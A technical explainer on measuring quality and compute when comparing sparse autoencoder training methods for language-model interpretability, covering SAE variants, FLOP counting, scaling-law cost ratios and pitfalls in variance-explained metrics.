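# Choosing a quality measure when comparing the training efficiency of sparse autoencoders

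## What a sparse autoencoder is and why its quality is hard to define

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network. Researchers adopted it for small language models in late 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

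Training an SAE takes a good deal of compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million units on 40 billion tokens of text for their work on GPT-4. Even the smaller training runs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours per SAE on one high-end GPU, and researchers rarely train only one. New training methods therefore appear regularly that are claimed to achieve equal quality with less compute. Quality is harder to measure than compute, for reasons that start with what an SAE does.

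### Activation vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's working state at a given token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE experiments use, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Researchers often take the vector from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but they also take it from single components inside a layer.

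It would be convenient if each unit of the network stood for one thing. Mostly they don't. Shu and colleagues describe a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents far more concepts than it has entries, each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the overlaps do little harm because only a few concepts are present at any one token. On this picture an activation x is a sum

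x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where the f's are the feature directions, m is much larger than the number of entries in x, and nearly all the coefficients a are zero.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons to represent each feature separately. An SAE does not strictly need the hypothesis to be true. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if some of the model's computation did not fit the hypothesis.

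### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of the original, written x̂:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and each latent has its own column in D, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. So x̂ is c plus a few of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Older methods for finding sparse sums run a new search for every vector, which does not scale to modern language models. An SAE's encoder instead estimates all the coefficients of the sum in one pass.

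For example, suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E equal those same directions, the offsets are zero, and σ keeps the largest entry and sets the others to zero. Given the activation (1.3, 1.6), the encoder takes its dot product with each row and gets 1.3, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06. σ keeps only the third, so z = (0, 0, 2.06). The decoder returns 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.236, 1.648). The squared distance from the original is 0.064² + 0.048² = 0.0064, or about 0.15% of the activation's squared length.

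Using the first two latents instead, firing at 1.3 and 1.6, would have rebuilt the vector exactly, but with two active latents rather than one. One direction with a small error may be a better description than two directions with none, but that depends on whether the third direction means anything, which the error doesn't measure.

### Width and L0

The width of an SAE is its total number of latents. The toy has three, and the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B have 73,728, or 32 for each entry of the activation vector. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range for L0, because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there. At a width of 73,728, an L0 of 160 means roughly 0.2% of the latents are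 active on a typical token.

An SAE's nominal width can overstate how many latents it uses, because some stop firing during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. They also cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Two SAEs of equal width may therefore have very different numbers of live latents, and the compute used on dead ones is mostly wasted.

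### The variants

Six designs often appear in efficiency comparisons. The original uses ReLU for σ, which zeroes negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' activations. In the toy example above, the penalty is 2.06λ for the single latent and 2.9λ for the exact pair, so the single latent has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 0.008.

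The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, meaning that latents fire more weakly than they should. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues give the simplest case, in which a single latent should fire at strength 1 and λ = 1. Training then minimises (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs half of what it should. Their Gated SAE avoids this by using two paths in the encoder. The first determines whether a latent fires and the second determines how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first.

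JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their strengths. TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, drops the penalty and keeps the k largest latents on every token. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the average is still k but the count per token can vary. In their data, it ranged from one latent on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

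Matryoshka SAEs differ from other designs in their loss and can use another design's σ. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation by itself. This pushes the earliest latents towards general concepts and leaves specific concepts to the later ones.

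Experimenters set L0 directly with TopK and BatchTopK, but with ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU they set λ and find out L0 afterwards. Matching two of these latter SAEs on sparsity can therefore take a whole sweep of training runs, and even then the match may be loose. "BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" criticizes an earlier comparison for using SAEs with significantly different sparsity.

### A stand-in for the real aim

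All six designs are trained to reconstruct activations well with few latents. People want an SAE for its latents, which they read and use to detect concepts and edit the model. They don't need the reconstructions, because they already have the original activations. Gao and colleagues state that the end goal is features useful for applications, not a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Researchers still optimise that trade-off because, as Karvonen and colleagues explain, a language model's internal features have no labels to train against.

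An SAE can do as well as possible on the stand-in and still miss the aim entirely. Both groups give the example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token. It could reach zero error at an L0 of 1 by holding a separate latent for every possible activation, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the model.

No one trains such an SAE, but the same pressure acts at ordinary widths. In an SAE on a small story-writing model, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a wider SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily". To see why, let p be the "female" direction and q be whatever is particular to Lily, so that the activation on the name is p + q. An SAE that represents p and q separately must fire two latents. If its Lily latent instead points along p + q, it fires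 only one, so it is sparser and reconstructs just as well. But the general latent is then an unreliable detector of female words, because it doesn't fire on "Lily". This is called feature absorption, and removing the L1 penalty does not eliminate it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with no L1 term, on toy data with known features.

The Matryoshka SAE paper describes two related distortions. In feature splitting, a latent for punctuation is replaced by separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. In composition, a single latent represents "red triangle" even though "red" and "triangle" are separate concepts. Wider SAEs have more room for both distortions. The paper cites a finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that when an SAE doubles in width, only about a third of the latents in the larger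 one represent anything new.

The gap can be measured on artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each sample from about 20 of them, and gave their SAEs the correct width and L0. They counted a true direction as recovered if some latent pointed nearly the same way. When every feature was equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered almost all of them. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice, all four designs tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.

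Random directions are a harsh and perhaps unrepresentative test, so the ranking of the designs may not carry over to language models. The more important result is that equal reconstruction error does not imply equally good latents. Four SAEs had the same reconstruction score, but one of them had found about five times as many of the true features as the others.

Nobody can run that check on a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features, and there may be no single correct list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Barez and colleagues add that two training runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. They advise treating an SAE as one of several valid approximate decompositions and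 no longer speaking of "the" true features.

The training objective is still useful. Karvonen and colleagues accept that pursuing it has produced interpretable latents, and they regard a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. Problems arise when people use the objective to rank SAEs that are all reasonably good. Findings on the value of extra width also differ. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs were generally better on both reconstruction error and their own measures of latent quality. The Matryoshka SAE paper reports that wider SAEs reach lower loss but often do worse on downstream tasks. Both findings can be true because the tests differ.

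### Four families of measure

Without a known correct answer to compare against, researchers use substitute measures, most of which belong to one of four families. Reconstruction error measures how far x̂ is from x. Spliced-in loss measures how well the language model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x during its forward pass. Tests on known concepts take something a person has labelled, such as the sentiment of a review, and check whether a few latents detect it, or whether editing those latents changes it and nothing else. Interpretability scores measure how accurately a language model can use a short written description of a latent to predict where that latent fires.

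Which SAE is best depends on the family of measures used. Even the first two families, which are closely related, can rank SAEs differently. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents. Karvonen and colleagues found a larger difference for Matryoshka SAEs, which did slightly worse than other designs on the usual sparsity and reconstruction measures but much better at separating one concept from another, an advantage that grew with width.

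Suppose a new training method reaches the baseline's reconstruction error with half the compute, but its latents show more absorption. The method halves the compute for someone who only needs accurate reconstructions. But someone who needs a dependable detector for a concept may save nothing, and may even have to train for longer than before to get one. A claimed compute saving therefore means little unless its author states which quality measure was held equal.

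## Counting compute and turning a score into a cost ratio

The size of a compute saving depends on how its author measures quality and how they count compute. Calculating the compute a training run used is mostly multiplication, but estimating how much the baseline would have needed to reach the new method's score is harder, because usually nobody trained the baseline that far.

### The cost of a training run

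An SAE with M latents, trained on activations with d entries, has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix of M × d weights each, so about 2Md weights in total. The usual rule for neural networks is that training takes 6 FLOPs per weight per token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, apply it to SAEs:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × 2Md × number of tokens

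By convention, the 6 FLOPs per weight per token are 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026), a paper on training sparse networks, counts as two FLOPs. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) counts the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, as twice the forward pass.

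Mudide and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where d = 768. Their baseline had 24,576 latents and was trained on 100,000 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 820 million tokens. So 2Md is 3.8 × 10⁷, and training takes 2.3 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the whole run.

### What sparse kernels save

The formula overstates the compute a good implementation needs, because nearly all the latents are zero on any given token. Mudide and colleagues list six main computations in a training step. Each takes 2Md FLOPs per token if the program doesn't skip the zeros, for a total of 12Md again. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called kernels, that do five of the six with little compute.

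| Computation | What it produces | Cost once the kernels skip zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | A value for every latent, before σ zeroes most of them | Full cost |
| Decoder forward pass | The reconstruction | Active latents only |
| Decoder gradient | Changes to the decoder's weights | Active latents only |
| Latent gradient | The direction in which each latent's activation should move | Active latents only |
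| Encoder gradient | Changes to the encoder's weights | Active latents only |
| Pre-bias gradient | Changes to the offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding | One multiplication per batch instead of one per token |

With 32 active latents out of 24,576, an operation restricted to active latents takes 0.13% of the compute it would take over all of them. Almost all the remaining compute is the encoder's forward pass, at 2Md or 3.8 × 10⁷ FLOPs per token, which gives the sixfold limit on savings that Gao and colleagues report. The encoder pass stays dense because the program must compute every latent's value before it can pick the k largest. Their extra loss term for reviving dead latents adds only about 10% more compute, since it can reuse the same encoder pass.

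A new method can therefore look efficient partly because its author ran the baseline with dense kernels. The kernels also affect how much compute a method saves. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) describes KronSAE, whose encoder computes a smaller set of intermediate values and builds each latent from a pair of them. The paper counts only the forward pass, with a sparse decoder, and reports that KronSAE can cut encoder FLOPs by more than 40% while explained variance drops by less than 1%. With sparse kernels, the encoder uses nearly all the compute in a training step, so a 40% cut in encoder FLOPs reduces the step's compute by about 40%. With dense kernels, the same cut saves only about 20%, because the decoder uses half the compute and KronSAE leaves it at full size.

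Sparse language models raise the same problem. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) counts their training compute twice, once for only the nonzero weights and once for a dense model with the same total number of weights, because current implementations often don't run faster when weights are zero. Its conclusions depend on which count is used. For SAEs, the safest practice is to state which kernels the count assumes and also report measured time, as Kurochkin and colleagues do for a training step.

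### The cost of the activations

Training an SAE also requires running the language model, and the formula leaves this out. A layer of GPT-2 small has about 12d² weights, or 7.1 million. A forward pass through eight layers, at two FLOPs per weight, takes about 1.1 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token, half of what dense SAE training takes. (This ignores the small cost of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers.)

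Suppose a new method cuts the compute for SAE training 8-fold. Total compute then falls only 2.4-fold, from 3.4 × 10⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token. Even if SAE training took no compute, the total would fall only 3-fold. The table gives the overall reduction in three situations, with compute in millions of FLOPs per token.

| Situation | Activations | SAE before | SAE after | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
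| Dense kernels, activations used once | 113 | 226 | 28 | 2.4-fold |
| Dense kernels, ten SAEs share the activations | 11 | 226 | 28 | 6.0-fold |
| Sparse kernels, activations used once | 113 | 38 | 4.7 | 1.3-fold |

Sharing these activations is realistic, since most studies train many SAEs on the same layer, but it requires storing them. At two bytes per entry, 820 million activations take up about 1.3 terabytes.

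Producing the activations takes more compute for deeper layers. For layers of this shape, it takes 2L/E times as much compute as dense SAE training, where L is the number of layers the text passes through and E is the number of latents per entry of the activation vector. With E = 32, as here, the two take equal compute at layer 16.

Gated SAEs need more compute per training step because their loss runs the decoder a second time, to check that the path that determines which latents fire could reconstruct the activation by itself. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues put the extra compute at 50% per step at equal width in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated SAE paper. They report that total training time usually grows by much less, because generating activations or reading them from disk takes up much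 of it. In the GPT-2 example, with dense kernels and no reuse, 50% more SAE compute is 33% more compute overall.

### The cost ratio

Let C_base(q) be the least compute with which the baseline reaches a score q, and C_new(q) the same for the new method. The cost ratio at that score is

R(q) = C_base(q) / C_new(q)

so R = 3 means that the baseline needs three times the compute. Researchers who study progress in language models call the same quantity the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of compute rather than a single number, since a method can help more at one scale than at another.

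The ratio should use the least compute needed to reach the score, because a baseline that trained for longer than necessary inflates it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. If AlexNet's original training run had stopped after 62 passes through the data, the same calculation would have given 30-fold.

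R doesn't depend on the units of the score. Two SAEs with equal normalised MSE also have equal FVE, and equal values of any other quantity that always rises or always falls with MSE, so R is the same whichever of these we use. The cost ratio at equal spliced-in loss, which is a different measure, may be larger or smaller, and may even fall on the other side of 1.

Dividing FLOPs by a score gives a comparison that depends on how the score is expressed. Suppose method A uses 1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and reaches a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.96, while method B uses 2 × 10¹⁶ and reaches 0.98. Measured in FLOPs per unit of FVE, A is about twice as efficient. If the same results are expressed as unexplained variances of 0.04 and 0.02, FLOPs times unexplained variance is 4 × 10¹⁴ for both methods, a tie. Squaring the unexplained variance first makes B twice as efficient. The data give no reason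 to prefer any of these answers. A useful comparison requires knowing how much compute A would need to reach 0.98, and one run of each method can't show that.

### Estimating the ratio from a few runs

The simplest remedy is to train the baseline at several compute budgets and interpolate. Suppose the baseline reaches an FVE of 0.960 with 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 0.968 with 4 × 10¹⁶, and the new method reaches 0.964 with 1 × 10¹⁶. The new method's score is halfway between the two baseline scores, so we estimate that the baseline would need 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to match it, which is halfway between the two baseline budgets on a logarithmic scale. The cost ratio is therefore about 2.8. Each point should come from a separate run with a training schedule set for that run's length. Mudide and colleagues, for example, lower the learning rate over the last 20% of training, so a checkpoint from the middle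 of such a run hasn't had the reduction that a complete shorter run would have had.

If the new method beats even the largest baseline run, the ratio of the two budgets is a lower bound on R. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses this approach for improvements to language models, but fits a scaling law when there are enough runs.

The usual form of such a law is

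loss = e + aC^(−b)

where C is compute, e is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted constants. Any error measure can play the part of the loss. Solving for compute gives C = (a / (loss − e))^(1/b). Now suppose that both methods use the same compute, and that the baseline ends with loss L_base and the new method with the lower loss L_new. Dividing the compute the baseline would need to reach L_new by the compute it used, the constant a cancels:

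R = ((L_base − e) / (L_new − e))^(1/b)

The cost ratio R is the ratio of the excess losses, raised to the power 1/b. If the new method used less compute than the baseline, R is also multiplied by the baseline's compute divided by the new method's compute.

When b is small, 1/b is large, and small differences in loss become large differences in compute. Gao and colleagues fitted this form to TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations:

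normalised MSE = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

with C as a fraction of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4. The formula gives 0.41 at a billionth of that compute and 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth. Both values fit the published plot, whose error axis runs from about 0.6 down to 0.2, though the smallest SAEs lie off the trend. Here 1/b is 11.9. Cutting the excess loss by 5% is therefore worth about 1.8 times the compute, and cutting it by 10% about 3.5 times.

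These figures only illustrate how steep the conversion can be. The fit is from 2024 and covers one method on one model, and its SAEs get wider as compute grows, so it assumes that MSE is comparable across widths, which Gao and colleagues themselves doubt. The conversion is also sensitive to its inputs:

- The percentages refer to the excess loss. At a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute the fitted loss is 0.307, of which 0.217 is excess. A 5% cut in the whole loss is then a 7% cut in the excess, worth 2.4 times the compute rather than 1.8.
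- An error of 1% in the excess shifts the ratio by about 13%.
- With b = 0.10 instead of 0.084, a 10% cut is worth 2.9 times the compute. With b = 0.07 it is worth 4.5 times.

Extrapolating beyond the measured runs makes an efficiency estimate much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that language-model training had become 3,360 times more efficient at the compute levels of 2023. When they changed the gap between two fitted exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, even though they had anchored the curve to a loss measured in their experiments.

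The steepness also means that a small drop in quality can cancel a saving in compute. For KronSAE, a 1% drop in explained variance, from 0.840 to about 0.832, raises the unexplained part by 5%. At the slope of the GPT-4 fit, accepting a 5% higher error would reduce the baseline's compute about 1.8-fold, while a 40% cut is only a 1.7-fold reduction. That slope may well not apply to the much smaller models that Kurochkin and colleagues used, but a 40% cut in compute for a 1% drop in explained variance doesn't by itself establish a cost ratio above 1.

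If the two methods have different exponents, the cost ratio changes with the score. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible part, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) also warns that a low threshold tends to understate progress. A cost ratio should therefore always be reported with the score at which it holds.

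### What to hold equal

Extra compute can go towards better reconstruction or a sparser code, so a comparison needs a rule for L0. The simplest rule is to hold L0 fixed, as Mudide and colleagues do at 32 for their scaling curves. If a design can't set L0 exactly, one can interpolate between results. Gao and colleagues do this with straight lines on logarithmic axes, and Kurochkin and colleagues fit a quadratic curve.

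A compute ratio measured at one L0 may not hold at another. Gao and colleagues also fitted the error of fully trained SAEs to width and L0 jointly, and found that excess error falls as the 0.16th power of width at an L0 of 32 and as the 0.25th power at 256. Cutting excess error by 10% takes 1.9 times the width at the lower L0 and 1.5 times at the higher one. Wider SAEs also need more tokens to converge, roughly in proportion to the 0.65th power of width on GPT-4, so the same cut takes 2.9 times the compute at an L0 of 32 and 2.0 times at 256.

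The alternative is to compare whole curves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated and ordinary SAEs at many values of λ and found that the Gated ones recovered more of the language model's loss at any given L0. This is better evidence than a win at a single L0, but it doesn't summarise the difference in one number. A forum post, *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, proposes fitting one curve across all the L0 values and reporting a single factor, which comes to about 2.7 in favour of Gated SAEs on someone else's data. This factor isn't a cost ratio, because it relates the increase in the model's loss to sparsity rather than to compute. For attention and MLP activations, the curve needed a second parameter, so a single factor no longer described the difference.

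*Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* (Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks a single loss that combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. This avoids the need to match L0, but the resulting ratio depends on the weight given to sparsity.

SAEs can be compared at equal FLOPs or at equal width, and Mudide and colleagues do both for their Switch SAE. A Switch SAE consists of N SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. In the FLOP-matched comparison, each expert is as wide as the baseline, so the Switch SAE has N times as many latents for about the same compute per token. In the width-matched comparison, the experts have 24,576 latents in total, the same as the baseline, and the compute per token is about N times lower. The Switch SAE had lower error than TopK when FLOPs were matched and higher error when width was matched.

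Neither matching FLOPs nor matching width gives a cost ratio directly. Matching FLOPs gives a difference in score, which you can convert into compute using the baseline's scaling curve. But it doesn't account for the extra memory a wider SAE needs or the extra latents to explain. Matching width leaves both compute and score unequal. Mudide and colleagues report up to 128 times fewer FLOPs per activation at the quality of a ReLU SAE, which was worse than TopK. That figure also leaves out the router. With 128 experts, the router holds a quarter of the weights used on each token, so their own formula gives a 96-fold reduction when the router is included. For Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues matched FLOPs by making the baseline 50% wider. The Gated SAEs' advantage would have looked larger at equal width.

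The remaining choice is how long to train. The easiest rule is to train every method on the same number of tokens, as Kurochkin and colleagues do, reporting FLOP savings separately. This favours methods that learn quickly, which may not be the ones that end up best. Training to convergence removes that advantage but takes a lot of compute. On GPT-2 small, tokens to convergence grew as about the 0.6th power of width, so doubling the width roughly triples the compute. Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train their SAE with 16 million latents to convergence.

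Comparisons that stop before convergence also depend more on tuning. Gao and colleagues found that batch size and gradient clipping had a substantial effect on the best error for a given compute budget, but little effect on the error at convergence. The best learning rate was about four times higher for the fixed budget than for convergence. A baseline with settings taken from a run to convergence is therefore at a disadvantage when the compute budget is fixed. They suggest that in practice one would train for a length between these two.

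### When there is no ratio

If two curves cross, no single cost ratio describes them well, because the baseline needs less compute on one side of the crossing and the new method needs less on the other. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes language-model methods like this, which help little or even do harm at low compute but help a great deal at high compute. A ratio can still be calculated at each score, but an average over scores would be misleading on both sides of the crossing.

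If the baseline saturates below the new method's score, no amount of compute lets it catch up, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined. For targets below the baseline's ceiling, the ratio is defined, but choosing a target close enough to the ceiling can make it arbitrarily large. A ratio in the hundreds may therefore mean only that the baseline had stopped improving.

Finally, the score may fall as compute rises, as some scores on known concepts do when SAEs get wider. The SAE trained with the least compute then scores best, and the "least compute" for a given score depends only on how small an SAE the experimenter happened to train. In this case, it is better to plot both methods' scores at several matched amounts of compute than to report a ratio.

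## Reconstruction error and variance explained

Most claims about SAE training efficiency rest on reconstruction error. Over N tokens with activations x and reconstructions x̂, the mean squared error (MSE) is

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v. Activations differ greatly in size between layers and models, so an MSE of 5 means nothing by itself. Normalised MSE therefore divides the error by that of a trivial reconstruction, which returns the mean activation x̄ for every token:

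normalised MSE = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

FVE = 1 − normalised MSE

Many papers call normalised MSE the fraction of variance unexplained. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does only as well as predicting the mean. It can exceed 1, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then negative.

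### How published versions differ

Researchers use these names for scores computed with different formulas. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation's entries from that activation, scale the result to length 1, and measure all errors on these rescaled vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a normalised MSE of 0.129, also on centred inputs of length 1. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the original scale and subtract the mean of the training data, while *FineScope* (2025) uses the mean of each batch.

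*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the squared error with the variance of the error, so an SAE that missed every activation by the same vector would get a perfect score. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) computes FVE "per token and aggregated", which could mean averaging the ratios for each token or adding up the errors across tokens before dividing (pooling). Papers also differ in whether they include the start-of-text token, whose activation is often very large.

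Suppose, for example, that a text has four tokens with activations (42, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2) and (4, 0), and the first is the start-of-text token. SAE A reconstructs them with squared errors of 10, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. SAE B has squared errors of 2, 1, 1 and 0.8, so it reconstructs the start token better and the other three worse.

| Version of FVE | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all tokens | 0.991 | 0.996 |
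| Pooled, start token left out | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Pooled, start token left out, no mean subtracted | 0.946 | 0.892 |
| One ratio per token, then averaged, all tokens | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Activations scaled to length 1, pooled, all tokens | 0.879 | 0.763 |

Whether the mean is subtracted affects only the denominator, which is the same for both SAEs. Either way, B leaves twice as much variance unexplained as A, and a ratio of their training compute would also be unchanged. However, scores from papers that make different choices can't be compared.

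The other choices change how much each token's error counts, so they can change the ranking. B ranks higher when the measure pools over all tokens, because the start token then dominates the result. A ranks higher if the start token is left out, if the ratio is computed separately for each token, or if all activations have length 1.

### Very large activations

The toy example exaggerates less than one might expect. Delisle and Tan studied ten language models, in most of which a few entries at a few tokens are so large that one direction accounts for most of the variance. This direction is the first principal component, or PC1. If w is its share of the variance, then

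normalised MSE = w × (unexplained share along PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share outside PC1)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.89%. The SAEs there leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but this is only 0.04% of the total variance, and the reported FVE is 0.9996.

The score then depends heavily on the test text. Delisle and Tan evaluated one publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on text cut into chunks of different lengths. Its FVE was 0.976 with chunks of 128 tokens, 0.937 with 512 and 0.881 with 2,049. First tokens make up a smaller share of longer chunks, so fewer huge activations inflate the score. Outside PC1, the SAE explained 81 to 82% of the variance at all three lengths.

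The ranking of methods can also depend on which tokens or directions are measured. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan trained one SAE on all activations and another on all but the largest. On all tokens, the first had a normalised MSE of 0.004 and the second 3.5, which is far worse than predicting the mean. On tokens with activations of ordinary size, the second was slightly better, at 0.0930 against 0.0944. In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions vary by similar amounts, raised the total error 2.4-fold but cut the error outside PC1 by 39%.

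Leaving out the first token sometimes stops PC1 from dominating the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. Scaling each activation to a standard length also helps. For one of the GPT-2 SAEs that Gao and colleagues released, the unexplained share of variance is 10.9 times as high outside PC1 as it is overall on raw activations, but 1.03 times as high on normalised ones.

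The safest choice is to report both the total error and the error outside PC1, along with the rule for which tokens are counted. The error outside PC1 is not enough by itself because it omits a component the language model depends on. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1 with its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's next-token loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

### What the measure is good for

Computing reconstruction error takes only held-out activations and one pass through the SAE. It requires no labels, and the rest of the language model doesn't have to run. The error also falls smoothly as training compute increases, which makes it the easiest measure to convert into a compute ratio. It varies little between training runs, so small differences are usually detectable.

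The measure is also close to the training objective, and for TopK SAEs it is almost identical. It is therefore a good test of whether a training procedure that uses less compute, for example after a change to the kernels or the encoder, still optimises that objective equally well. It is less fair to methods that deliberately optimise something else, such as Matryoshka SAEs.

Squared error also treats all directions alike. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error allocates an SAE's capacity by distance in activation space and doesn't directly measure whether some target can still be predicted from the reconstruction. A small component of the activation may carry the information someone needs, and losing it would barely change the error. The text-to-speech paper's error of 0.129 therefore can't show that the latents preserve most of the "semantic variance", although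 the paper takes it as a sign that they do.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* that raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 on Qwen3-1.7B had little effect on FVE but generally improved the model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions.

### Scores close to 1

An FVE of 0.987 leaves 18% more variance unexplained than an FVE of 0.989 (0.013 versus 0.011), though both round to 0.99. If error were proportional to compute to the power −0.1, with no floor, raising FVE from 0.987 to 0.989 would take about five times the compute.

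Rounding adds to the problem. A reported FVE of 0.989 could be anything from 0.9885 to 0.9895, so the unexplained variance is uncertain by about 5% either way. It is better to report normalised MSE to three significant figures and plot it on a logarithmic axis.

### What the remaining error contains

Evidence suggests that more width and more training would not remove all of the unexplained part, as they eventually would if it consisted only of features the SAE had not yet learned. Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves fit substantially better with a constant term, or floor, and they suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible cause.

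The size of this error floor is uncertain. The compute curve for GPT-4 gives 0.09, while the fit to fully trained SAEs gives about 0.20 at an L0 of 32 and 0.17 at an L0 of 256. The floor in the second fit depends on how many latents may fire, so it can't consist only of noise in the activations.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates two parts of the error that stay mostly constant as SAEs get wider. One is a dense component of the activation, which a sparse sum represents badly, and the other is error that the SAE itself introduces. At large widths these two parts make up most of the error, which explains why a small SAE's error on a token predicts a larger SAE's error on the same token so well.

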